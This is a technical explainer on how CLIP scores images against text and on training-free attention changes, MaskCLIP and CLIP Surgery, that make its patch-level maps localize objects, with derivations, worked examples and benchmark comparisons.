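# Training-free attention changes that make CLIP's patch maps localize objects

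## How CLIP scores an image and why its patch outputs are hard to read

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), after training it on about 400 million images with their captions. Researchers have since built it into systems for classification, image retrieval, segmentation and image generation. The score is a single number for the whole image, so it does not show where the named object is.

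A simple way to map where an image matches a text is to compare the text with the vector that CLIP's image encoder outputs for each small square of the image, and colour each square by the result. The map is often close to the reverse of what one would expect. For the text "dog", for example, the grass lights up and the dog stays dark. A family of methods corrects these maps without training. They keep CLIP's learned weights but change how the image encoder uses them, mostly in its last block. Details of the original computation determine what these methods change and whether the corrected map still explains CLIP's score.

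### Two encoders, one number

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection into a shared space, so an image $I$ becomes a vector $F_I$ and a text $T$ becomes a vector $F_T$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S(I,T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores how long the vectors are.

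Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. CLIP scores every image in the batch against every text, which gives an $N\times N$ table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss is a cross-entropy taken in both directions, with a learned scale $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau S_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau S_{ji}}}\right]$$

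The first term falls when image $i$ scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The second does the same for caption $i$ and the other images. Adding a constant to every score in the table changes neither term, so a cosine of 0.25 means little until it is compared with the cosines for other texts or other images. To classify an image with CLIP, a user makes this comparison by writing texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and taking the one with the highest score.

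### The last block, step by step

Most work on patch maps uses a vision transformer as the image encoder. It cuts the image into squares, turns each square into a vector (a patch token), and adds one extra vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any particular place in the image. The most common version, ViT-B/16, uses squares 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patch tokens. Twelve blocks of the same design, applied one after another, then update all the tokens.

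Write $x_0$ for the class token as it enters the last block and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the patch tokens. The equations below follow Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, with each token written separately. LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. The block first makes three linear projections of every token, its query, key and value:

$$q_i=W_q\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i),\qquad k_i=W_k\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i),\qquad v_i=W_v\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

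It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one ($d$ is the length of a key):

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Token $i$ then receives the average of all the values under those weights, after an output projection $W_o$:

$$o_i=W_o\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

The residual connection adds this to what the token carried on entry, and the feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each token separately, adds its own output on top:

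$$u_i=x_i+o_i,\qquad z_i=u_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u_i))$$

A last normalization and a projection $P$ carry the result into the space that images share with text:

$$f_i=P\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i)$$

In practice, the block splits the query, key and value channels into several groups, or heads. Each head computes its own softmax weights, and the block joins the heads' outputs before applying $W_o$.

OpenAI also released versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older design built from convolutions. A ResNet has no class token and produces a grid of feature vectors, 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel image. CLIP adds a final attention-pooling layer that combines the grid into a single vector, the image embedding, using the average of the grid as the query and the grid positions as keys and values. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this layer as essentially the same as a transformer's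 attention layer and applies the same analysis to both.

### What the score leaves out

The image embedding is $F_I=f_0$, the final output of the class token. It does not depend on the patch tokens' outputs $f_1,\dots,f_n$. Deleting $o_i$, $u_i$, $z_i$ and $f_i$ for every patch in the last block would not change CLIP's score for any image and text.

Grad-CAM is an older technique that builds a heat map from the gradients of a score with respect to a layer's outputs. When Zhao and colleagues adapted it to CLIP, they had to use the second-to-last layer, because the final layer's patch tokens never enter the score and so have no gradients. The training loss also depends on the images only through $f_0$, so no training step pushed a final patch output towards the text that describes it, or towards anything else.

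This does not mean that the patches have no influence. Setting $i=0$ in the equations above gives

$$o_0=W_o\sum_j a_{0j}v_j$$

and this sum runs over all the patches. Their keys help to decide the weights and their values are what the class token averages, a route that *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses as a source of local features. Earlier blocks matter too, since they shape the vectors from which those keys and values come. So training did fit $W_k$ and $W_v$ to patch tokens, whereas it fitted the last block's $W_q$ and feed-forward network to the class token alone. Reading a patch's final output means running those weights on inputs for which nobody ever tuned them.

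Most authors conclude that CLIP's patch outputs are hard to read because training optimizes only the class token. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) gives this reason for the weakness of CLIP's local features, and Alama, Jariwala and colleagues (2025), in *RADSeg*, give it for the poor spatial precision of patch tokens in models of this kind. *ATAS* (2025) starts from the same observation but uses further training, rather than a training-free change, to transfer the class token's alignment with text to the patches. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A lack of supervision would explain patch outputs that are unrelated to the text, but not the measured outputs, which are wrong in a consistent direction.

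### From patch outputs to a map

Nothing in the arithmetic stops anyone from computing a score for each patch. The outputs $f_1,\dots,f_n$ have the same length as the text vector, so one can take

$$s_i=\frac{f_i\cdot F_T}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}$$

for every patch and put the numbers back in their places on the grid. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) describes this rearrangement of the last block's output as the way to get dense features from CLIP. The result is a patch-text map.

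One of the two ways researchers use such maps is to draw a heat map for a single text. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method CLIP Surgery, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales it so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Rescaling makes small differences between cosines visible but discards their absolute level, so even the map for an object that is not in the image has a bright spot.

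The other use is open-vocabulary segmentation, which labels every pixel with one of a set of categories given as free text. Lan and colleagues compute one map per category and give each patch the category with the highest cosine. The maps need no rescaling, because scores are compared only across categories at the same patch. The same maps can work for segmentation and fail for the other use. A patch on the dog may score higher for "dog" than for "cat", and so get the right label, even though the grass behind it scores higher for "dog" than the dog does.

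### Two measures, and one picture with four patches

The usual measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union, mIoU. If $P_c$ is the set of pixels that a method assigns to class $c$ and $G_c$ the set that human annotators assigned to it, then over $C$ classes

$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{|P_c\cap G_c|}{|P_c\cup G_c|}$$

A perfect match gives 100% and no overlap gives 0.

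Li and colleagues added a measure of their own, mean score contrast (mSC), which works on the rescaled map $M$ directly. For each image and each object in it, they take the average map value on the object and subtract the average on everything else:

$$\mathrm{mSC}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{classes}}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{images}}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{p\in G}M_p-\operatorname*{mean}_{p\notin G}M_p\right]$$

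It runs from −100% to 100%. A negative value means that the background outshines the object.

Suppose an image has four patches, with a dog on patches 1 and 2 and grass on patches 3 and 4. The patches' cosines with "a photo of a dog" are 0.23, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.22. Rescaling them gives map A in the table. Map B comes from the same four cosines in a different order. To compute the overlap, we count a patch as "dog" if its rescaled value is at least 0.5.

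| | Patch 1 (dog) | Patch 2 (dog) | Patch 3 (grass) | Patch 4 (grass) | IoU for "dog" | Score contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 33.3% | −40% |
| Map B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 33.3% | +40% |

Both maps mark patches 1 and 3, so each has an overlap of one third, with one correct patch out of the three that either the map or the annotator marked. Only the score contrast shows that map A is brighter on the grass and map B is brighter on the dog. A map that marked all four patches would get a higher overlap, 50%, even though it located nothing.

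### The unmodified model

Li and colleagues measured the maps of unmodified CLIP with five image encoders on four datasets. On VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with outlines for twenty kinds of object, ViT-B/16 has an mIoU of 17.36 and an mSC of −19.86. The corrections have to improve on these figures. The table shows three of the five encoders, with all values in percent.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 mIoU | ResNet-50 mSC | ViT-B/16 mIoU | ViT-B/16 mSC | ViT-L/14 mIoU | ViT-L/14 mSC |
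|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | 28.18 | −26.50 | 27.87 | −18.84 | 27.89 | −18.34 |
| VOC 2012 | 17.78 | −27.88 | 17.36 | −19.86 | 17.24 | −24.42 |
| PASCAL Context | 16.98 | −14.02 | 15.76 | −16.73 | 15.62 | −20.26 |
| COCO 2017 | 10.53 | −19.17 | 9.74 | −23.37 | 9.64 | −27.51 |

All twenty combinations of encoder and dataset have a negative mSC, from −9.90 to −27.88. If the patch outputs were noise with respect to the text, mSC should be close to zero. The larger ViT-L/14 has a more negative mSC than ViT-B/16 on three of the four datasets. Most of this is not visible in mIoU, which on VOC 2012 stays between 17.24 and 18.06 for all five encoders while mSC varies by eight points. mIoU differs much more between datasets, probably in large part because objects fill different shares of the image.

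The inversion also implies that the patch outputs contain information about where the object is. Replacing every map value $M$ with $1-M$ exactly flips the sign of the contrast. Li and colleagues compare CLIP with an earlier method, RCLIP, whose ResNet-50 contrasts exactly match those of such a reversed map, for instance +27.88 on VOC 2012. RCLIP's mIoU on that dataset is 41.17, against 17.78 for the unmodified map. Proposed explanations for what goes wrong in the last block range from the attention weights to the residual connection.

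### Why figures from different papers do not line up

Lan and colleagues report an mIoU of 16.2 for the same unmodified ViT-B/16 on VOC21. Its closeness to Li and colleagues' 17.36 is a coincidence, because the two evaluations differ. Li and colleagues resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, averaged the text vectors of 85 prompt templates, and scored each label known to be in the image separately. Lan and colleagues resized images to a shorter side of 448 pixels, ran the encoder over them in a sliding window, and chose among 21 classes for every pixel, the twenty objects plus "background".

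The background class greatly affects the score. In the same paper, the same unmodified model scores 41.8 on VOC20, which is the same dataset without that class. The VOC20 evaluation ignores pixels that belong to none of the twenty classes, so a map that spills onto the grass is not penalized. This matters especially here, because an evaluation that ignores the background can hardly detect a map that favours it.

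Results also depend on how the classes are worded. Some researchers give one class several names and add up or merge the results. SCLIP, a training-free method, scored 59.1 on VOC21 with such renaming in its developers' evaluation, and 51.4 when Lan and colleagues reran it without renaming, under their own settings.

Sliding windows come in because OpenAI trained CLIP on small images. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Window*, describe the usual workaround: cut a larger image into overlapping windows of a size that CLIP can handle, process each separately, and average the scores where windows overlap. Authors choose different image sizes, windows and steps between windows. Lee and colleagues sorted existing results by these choices and ran one method of their own, which adds an exchange of information between windows to the earlier ProxyCLIP, under three of the settings:

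| Shorter side | Window | Step | Several names per class | Average mIoU, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 448 | 224 | no | 41.9 |
| 448 | 336 | 112 | background only | 42.9 |
| 336 | 224 | 112 | yes | 44.0 |

Every row uses the same method, and the scores span 2.1 points. In the one setting where Lee and colleagues list both methods, theirs beats plain ProxyCLIP by 0.6 points.

Alama and colleagues complain that earlier work mixed image resolutions so freely that nobody could tell whether a better score came from the method or from larger images. They tried to isolate the effect of resolution by rerunning earlier methods under three limits on image size, ignoring the background label throughout. NACLIP, which alters CLIP's own last block and uses no second model, averaged 38.22 under the lowest limit and 38.73 under the highest. ResCLIP, a method of the same type, went from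 39.54 to 40.64. For methods that work inside CLIP, higher resolution therefore seems to add about a point at most. Class names and the background class can affect the score far more.

Papers from 2026 still differ in image size and window size. *PEARL* (2026) resizes images to a shorter side of 336 pixels, or 560 for the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, and uses windows of 224 pixels. *Perceptual Anchoring* (2026) uses a shorter side of 336, or 448 for Cityscapes and ADE20K, with windows of 336. A gap of a point or two between scores from two such papers is therefore no evidence that one method is better than the other, unless the same people ran both methods under the same settings.

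## MaskCLIP: reading the value vectors without the last attention step

MaskCLIP, the earliest of the training-free corrections, changes only the attention step of the last block. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) argued in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* that CLIP already has a usable description of each part of the image, but that this step blends the descriptions together, so MaskCLIP leaves out the blending.

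Zhou and colleagues first tried a more conventional approach. They put CLIP's weights into DeepLab, a standard segmentation network, and trained it on images with labelled pixels. Every variant did well on classes with training labels but poorly on classes without them. They suspected that training had broken the link between CLIP's image features and its text vectors, so they looked for a way to use CLIP without changing any of its weights.

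The MaskCLIP paper argues that CLIP's features should carry local meaning because of the captions it was trained on. To match a photograph with a sentence about a batter getting ready to swing while an umpire looks on, CLIP would have to pick out the man, the bat and the umpire separately. This argument isn't conclusive. A training batch seldom contains two baseball scenes, so a model that registered only "baseball" would usually find the right caption. MaskCLIP is a fairly direct test of whether the local descriptions exist.

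### The image embedding as a weighted sum

The derivation is simplest for the attention-pooling layer of CLIP's ResNet version. Let $\bar{q}$ be the query for the grid's average, and let $k_i$ and $v_i$ be the key and value at grid position $i$. With $C$ a constant and $\mathcal{F}$ the linear layer at the end, the image embedding is

$$F_I=\mathcal{F}\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big),\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(\bar{q}\cdot k_i/C)}{\sum_m\exp(\bar{q}\cdot k_m/C)}$$

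The weights $a_i$ sum to one and $\mathcal{F}$ is linear, so it makes no difference whether the layer averages first and projects afterwards or the other way round:

$$F_I=\sum_i a_i\,\mathcal{F}(v_i)$$

Each $\mathcal{F}(v_i)$ belongs to one position in the image and has the same length as the text vector. Taking the dot product with the text on both sides gives

$$F_I\cdot F_T=\sum_i a_i\,\big(\mathcal{F}(v_i)\cdot F_T\big)$$

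The bracket on the right is a score for a single position, and MaskCLIP's map consists of these scores. To compute them, Zhou and colleagues remove the query and key projections and apply the value projection and $\mathcal{F}$ to each grid position separately. The text vectors of the class names then serve as the classifier, without any further training.

The equations leave out the division of the channels into heads, as Zhou and colleagues note. Each head has its own weights, so the exact expression is

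$$F_I=\sum_h\sum_i a_i^{(h)}\,\mathcal{F}_h\big(v_i^{(h)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the heads, $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the part of $\mathcal{F}$ that acts on head $h$, and the constant bias is omitted. MaskCLIP adds up $\mathcal{F}_h(v_i^{(h)})$ over the heads with equal weight. Its patch vectors therefore average exactly to the image embedding only if all heads distribute their attention in the same way.

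Even with one head, the identity does not prove that $\mathcal{F}(v_i)$ describes what is at position $i$. Training constrained only the sum, and many different sets of terms have the same sum. Earlier layers have also mixed information between positions, so the value vector of a grass patch may partly describe the dog beside it. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that each term describes its own position, and the evidence for this is how well the resulting maps segment images.

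### Why the unmodified layer fails

An alternative is to read the ordinary patch outputs, which keeps the attention step and gives every position its own query. Zhou and colleagues use this as their baseline. They attribute its failure to the queries, because only the global query $\bar{q}$ affected the loss during training. In a copy of CLIP's ResNet code on Hugging Face, the pooling layer returns only the output for the first token, which is the average.

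An example with invented numbers shows how an untrained query can make the map wrong. In the picture with a dog on patches 1 and 2 and grass on patches 3 and 4, suppose that the projected value vectors have dot products of 4, 3, 1 and 0 with the text "dog", so the dog patches correctly score higher than the grass. If patch 1 attends mostly to the grass, with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, its output scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1. If patch 3, on the grass, attends mostly to the dog, with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, its output scores 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 2.9. The map is then brighter on patch 3 than on patch 1, although patch 3's value vector has the lower score.

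MaskCLIP rules this out by making each patch attend only to itself. Lan and colleagues describe the method in these terms, as setting the attention matrix of the last block to the identity matrix. In the notation for the transformer block, $a_{ij}$ becomes 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so that

$$o_i=W_o\sum_j a_{ij}v_j=W_o v_i$$

The queries and keys drop out of the calculation, which is why deleting them and fixing the matrix come to the same thing.

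### What remains of the last block in a vision transformer

Zhou and colleagues note that the last attention layer of a vision transformer differs from the ResNet's pooling layer in two ways. Its global query comes from the class token instead of an average, and it has a residual connection. To apply their method to the transformer, they add the layer's input back to its output, so a patch becomes $u_i=x_i+W_o v_i$. They don't mention the feed-forward network that follows.

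Later descriptions differ on this point. In *Grounding Everything*, Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023) write that MaskCLIP discards the last layer's feed-forward network and that removing it corrects the inverted map.

Code from a later project contradicts them. In *CLIP-DINOiser*, Wysoczańska, Siméoni and colleagues (2023) built a segmentation method on MaskCLIP's features, and Wysoczańska's released implementation is labeled as a modified version of the original MaskCLIP code. It computes the projected value $W_o v_i$, adds the block's input $x_i$, and then adds the output of the feed-forward network. This is the original block except that the identity matrix replaces the attention weights. An experiment by Lan and colleagues, in the supplement to *ClearCLIP*, provides independent support. When they removed the residual connection and the feed-forward network from MaskCLIP, its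 score on the street scenes of Cityscapes rose from 12.6 to 24.7 and its score on VOC20 fell from 74.9 to 61.4. The version they started from must therefore have contained at least one of the two parts, and by their account it contained both.

MaskCLIP for vision transformers therefore almost certainly keeps the residual connection and the feed-forward network, and any gain comes from the attention weights. Bousselham and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a part that the method keeps.

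Keeping those parts also weakens the derivation. For a ResNet, the patch vectors are terms of the image embedding, apart from the complication with heads. In a transformer, the class token's final value starts from $x_0+\sum_j a_{0j}W_o v_j$, whereas MaskCLIP's patch vector starts from $x_i+W_o v_i$, and $x_i$ does not enter the image embedding directly. The feed-forward network and the normalizations are also nonlinear, so the patch outputs no longer add up to the embedding. The objection to the untrained queries applies to the feed-forward network too, because in this block it was trained only on the class token.

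The name also causes confusion because two other, unrelated methods share it. The first, presented by Dong, Bao and colleagues in *MaskCLIP* (2023), trains a model like CLIP from the start. It adds a second objective in which the model sees a partly hidden image and predicts the features of the full one. The second method uses a separate network to propose object outlines and a CLIP-based encoder to refine and classify them. It learns from human-drawn masks, and Bousselham and colleagues list its score on PASCAL Context as 45.9, which is not the training-free method's score.

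### Key smoothing and prompt denoising

Reading each value vector alone gives speckled maps, because neighbouring patches on the same object can get different labels. Zhou and colleagues propose two fixes that need no training.

Key smoothing brings back the keys that MaskCLIP had thrown away. Unlike the patch queries, the patch keys did receive training, because the global query compares itself with all of them. If two patches have similar keys, Zhou and colleagues reason, they should get similar predictions. Let $\mathrm{pred}_i$ be the list of class scores at patch $i$. Key smoothing replaces it with a sum over all patches:

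$$\mathrm{pred}_i\leftarrow\sum_j\cos(k_i,k_j)\,\mathrm{pred}_j$$

The published equation also has $\mathrm{pred}_i$ on the right, which must be a misprint, because it would then only rescale each patch's own scores and never change a label. The operation resembles attention between keys, except that it acts on the class scores instead of the features and has no softmax to concentrate the weights on the best matches.

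Zhou and colleagues found that a few classes often dominate the maps after key smoothing, which labelled every pixel "horse" in one of their images. This is the method's worst failure, and the missing softmax is a likely cause. If most keys in an image are moderately similar, every patch receives nearly the same sum, so every patch gets the class with the largest total.

Prompt denoising shortens the list of classes. Bousselham and colleagues count an average of about five of PASCAL Context's 59 main classes per image, so more than fifty of the names can only cause errors. MaskCLIP first predicts with the full list, then drops every class whose confidence stays below 0.5 at all patches and predicts again with the remaining classes.

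### The results of 2021

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on PASCAL Context, ignoring the background class, and on COCO-Stuff, which has 80 object classes and 91 classes of surroundings and materials. They resized images to 512 × 512 pixels and averaged the text vectors of 85 prompt templates. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| | Context, ResNet-50 | Context, ViT-B/16 | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-50 | COCO-Stuff, ViT-B/16 |
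|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified patch outputs | 8.3 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| MaskCLIP | 18.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| with key smoothing | 21.0 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| with prompt denoising | 19.0 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| with both | 21.8 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 14.6 |

Skipping the attention step more than doubles every score. With ViT-B/16 on PASCAL Context, it adds 12.7 points, and the two refinements together add another 3.8. The ResNet results are better evidence that the attention step degrades the map, because the ResNet's pooling layer has no residual connection or feed-forward network that could also be responsible. Removing the attention step there adds 10.2 points on PASCAL Context.

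These are segmentation scores, so they don't establish that the map for a single text is brighter on the object than around it.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on web photographs, using labels that no segmentation dataset covers, such as "Batman", "Joker" and "red car". The masks they show look plausible, but they did not measure their accuracy. The method can still only choose from the class names it is given. PASCAL Context has no class for a teddy bear, so MaskCLIP labelled one "bedclothes". In a follow-up called MaskCLIP+, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate segmentation network on MaskCLIP's predictions, which raised the ViT-B/16 scores to 31.1 and 18.0.

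Another experiment asked whether MaskCLIP inherits CLIP's tolerance of damaged images. Zhou and colleagues applied eight kinds of corruption to PASCAL Context at five levels of severity. At the mildest level the ViT-B/16 version kept between 17.3 and 21.6 of its 21.7 points, while the ResNet-50 version fell from 18.5 to as low as 9.9. For the severest level they added a comparison with a ViT-B/16 network that they had trained on the dataset's pixel labels:

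| Corruption, severest level | MaskCLIP, ResNet-50 | MaskCLIP, ViT-B/16 | Trained on labels, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Shot noise | 2.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Impulse noise | 2.1 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Speckle noise | 5.6 | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 4.3 | 14.1 | 37.1 |
| JPEG compression | 7.6 | 14.5 | 39.8 |

MaskCLIP scores higher than the trained network under three kinds of noise, though at scores too low to be useful. Under Gaussian noise, it keeps 31% of its score on clean images, while the trained network keeps 9%. It has no such advantage under blur or compression. Under Gaussian blur, for example, MaskCLIP keeps 65% and the trained network keeps 68%. MaskCLIP's robustness to noise is much greater with the transformer than with the ResNet.

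### Later reruns

Other groups have since run MaskCLIP under their own settings, with different results. On COCO-Stuff, Lan and colleagues measured a rise from 4.4 to 16.4 with ViT-B/16, compared with 4.3 to 12.5 for Zhou and colleagues. On VOC20, Lan and colleagues report 74.9 for MaskCLIP, while Wysoczańska and colleagues got 61.8 with weights from OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP, and also list 53.7 from earlier work. The improvement over unmodified CLIP is larger than these differences, but a comparison between MaskCLIP and a newer method depends heavily on which MaskCLIP score it uses.

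The same rerun with OpenCLIP is more informative about key smoothing than the original two datasets are. The class counts in the table come from Bousselham and colleagues, who did not give one for Cityscapes.

| Dataset | Classes per image | MaskCLIP | With key smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC20 | 1.5 | 61.8 | 71.9 |
| PASCAL Context, 59 classes | 4.8 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| ADE20K | 9.9 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
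| Cityscapes | – | 25.0 | 23.0 |

Smoothing helps a lot when an image contains one or two things, hardly helps when it contains ten, and hurts on street scenes, which are full of small objects. This fits the horse failure, because letting one class spread across the image does little damage if that class fills most of it. Wysoczańska and colleagues also tried using the similarity of CLIP's keys to average the patch features instead of the predictions, and the ADE20K score dropped to 7.7, about half of plain MaskCLIP's score. CLIP's keys apparently show only roughly which patches belong together.

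By 2025 the best methods scored much higher. Zhang (2025), in *CorrCLIP*, reports that the best result from CLIP alone is 40.6 on PASCAL Context with 59 classes and 26.9 on COCO-Stuff. CorrCLIP, which also uses other models, reaches 50.8 and 34.0. Differences in settings explain some of the gap with MaskCLIP's 21.7 and 12.5, but hardly most of it.

MaskCLIP performs worse with a larger CLIP model. When Lan and colleagues replaced ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14, its score fell from 74.9 to 30.1 on VOC20 and from 26.4 to 12.6 on PASCAL Context. This suggests that the attention weights aren't the only problem, since removing them would otherwise have worked about as well in the larger model. Lan and colleagues attribute the drop to the residual connection, which MaskCLIP keeps and whose values are much larger in ViT-L/14.

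## CLIP Surgery: value-value attention on a second path

MaskCLIP makes each patch in the last block attend only to itself. CLIP Surgery lets the patches attend to one another again, but computes the attention weights from the values instead of from queries and keys. It does this in several blocks, on a second path beside the original computation. Li and colleagues designed the method mainly for heat maps of a single text. The full method also subtracts features that all prompts share, and some scores below include that step.

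### From pooling to attention

In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) initially attributed the inverted maps to the way CLIP pools its patches into one image vector, rather than to attention. They froze CLIP, added a new pair of linear projections, and trained these with attention pooling, average pooling and max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each channel. Only max pooling gave maps that were brighter on the object. They concluded that averaging shifts features from the object to the background.

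To support this, they marked the patch in each channel whose value was closest to the pooled value. The marks cluster on a few patches under max pooling and scatter under the other two. But the patch closest to a maximum has the channel's highest value, while the patch closest to an average has a middling one, so averaging would probably scatter the marks in any network.

*CLIP Surgery for Better Explainability with Enhancement in Open-Vocabulary Tasks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) blames the query and key parameters, calling them erroneous and arguing that they link patches of opposite meaning. The 2025 journal version says more mildly that attention compares patches with one set of weights and averages them with another, and that CLIP had no local supervision to make the two agree. $W_q$ and $W_k$ are different matrices, so a dog patch's query need not resemble the keys of other dog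 patches. If it resembles the keys of grass patches instead, the dog patch receives their content.

An experiment from 2022 does not fit well with the explanation that bad attention causes the inversion. Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's image encoder with one that started from the weights of DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. The new encoder's attention picked out objects much better than CLIP's, yet the patch-text map still favoured the background. However, the evidence is only a few pictures, and they probably show the class token's attention, which could be good even if the patches' own attention is not.

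*TraceCLIP* suggests a narrower diagnosis. It compares the last block's value features with the same features weighted by the class token's attention to each patch. The plain value features localize objects weakly, and the weighted ones do substantially better. Those weights come from the same $W_q$ and $W_k$ that the CLIP Surgery preprint calls erroneous, so the matrices are useful when the query comes from the class token. The problem therefore probably lies in the patches' queries, which is also what Zhou and colleagues concluded for MaskCLIP.

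### Attention weights from the values

Value-value attention drops the queries and keys and compares each patch's value with every other value:

$$a^{vv}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(v_i\cdot v_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o^{vv}_i=W_o\sum_j a^{vv}_{ij}v_j$$

The dot product $v_i\cdot v_j$ is symmetric, so the similarity score between a dog patch and a grass patch is the same in either direction. Each patch's output is an average over patches with similar content.

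Take two dog patches with values (2, 0) and (1.8, 0.4) and a grass patch with value (0, 2), and leave out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The dot products of the first patch with the three values are 4, 3.6 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 36.6 and 1, which add up to 92.2, so the weights are 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. The same calculation for all three patches gives:

| Patch | Value | Weight on patch 1 | Weight on patch 2 | Weight on patch 3 | Average |
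|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dog) | (2, 0) | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | (1.90, 0.18) |
| 2 (dog) | (1.8, 0.4) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | (1.85, 0.24) |
| 3 (grass) | (0, 2) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 | (0.10, 1.90) |

The dog patches put almost no weight on the grass patches. In a real ViT-B/16, each head has 64 channels, so the block divides the dot products by 8, which makes the weights more even.

Patch 2 gives more weight to patch 1 than to itself, because patch 1 has the longer value vector. Li and colleagues motivate the method by saying that every token is most similar to itself. That is true of cosine similarity, but their equation uses dot products. The released code, xmed-lab's *CLIP Surgery*, divides the value vectors by their length only in a branch meant for ResNets, so in a transformer a patch with an unusually long value vector can still dominate its neighbours' averages.

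The averaging also smooths out differences between patches, reducing the distance between the two dog patches from 0.45 to 0.08 in one pass. This helps reduce the speckle that MaskCLIP produces, but several passes could erase important differences. *VL-AcneSeg* (2026) argues that one application of value-value attention suppresses a few dominant tokens, while repeated applications act as a low-pass filter and blur the spatial structure. Its method for outlining acne lesions therefore redesigns how value-value attention is applied.

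Value-value attention can't correct errors in the values. If earlier blocks have mixed information about the dog into a grass patch's value, that patch will be grouped with the dog patches. Value-value attention has nonetheless become a standard option. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) lists it with query-query and key-key attention as the usual forms of self-self attention.

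### Measuring attention on the foreground

To show that the original attention goes to the wrong places, Li and colleagues introduced a measure called mFSR. For one image and one label, they take the patch with the highest score on the map and look at its attention in the last block, averaged over the heads. If $A_p$ is its attention to patch $p$ and $G$ is the set of patches on the object, the measure starts from the ratio

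$$r=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}A_p}{\sum_p A_p}$$

and averages it over images and then over classes. They also plotted the share of samples whose ratio exceeds each of a range of thresholds. With value-value attention most samples pass, and with query-key attention only a few do.

A high ratio is a good sign only if the chosen patch lies on the object. In the earlier example of misleading attention, a grass patch outscored a dog patch because it gave most of its attention to the dog. The grass patch's ratio is 0.8, even though its attention pattern inverts the map.

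The definition does not specify which map supplies the highest-scoring patch. If Li and colleagues took this patch from each model's own map, the patch for unmodified CLIP would often lie on the background. A low ratio would mean that a background patch attends to the background, as it should. If they used the same patch on the object for both kinds of attention, the low ratio supports their diagnosis.

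The ratio also depends on the object's size, because attention spread evenly over the image gets a score equal to the fraction of the image the object covers. Value-value attention favours similar patches by construction, so it is bound to score well for a patch on the object. The ablations are better evidence because they measure the effect on the map.

### Two paths through the same blocks

A change to the last block doesn't affect any other block, but a change to block 7 alters the inputs to blocks 8 through 12, which were trained on the original inputs. Li and colleagues argue that the deviation grows from layer to layer until the model breaks down, so they leave the original path unchanged and collect the new attention outputs on a second path.

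In ViT-B/16, the first six blocks run as usual. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for patch $i$ as it enters block $l$ of the original path. The second path begins as a copy of $x_i^{(7)}$. In block 7, the encoder computes two attention outputs from the same input, one with query-key weights and one with value-value weights. The original path adds the query-key output, applies the feed-forward network and passes the result to block 8. The second path only adds the value-value output. The same happens in every later block, and after block 12 the second path holds

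$$\hat z_i=x_i^{(7)}+\sum_{l=7}^{12}o_i^{vv,(l)}$$

The usual final layer normalization and projection then turn $\hat z_i$ into a patch output, $\hat f_i=P\,\mathrm{LN}(\hat z_i)$, that can be compared with the text. The class token's output comes from the original path.

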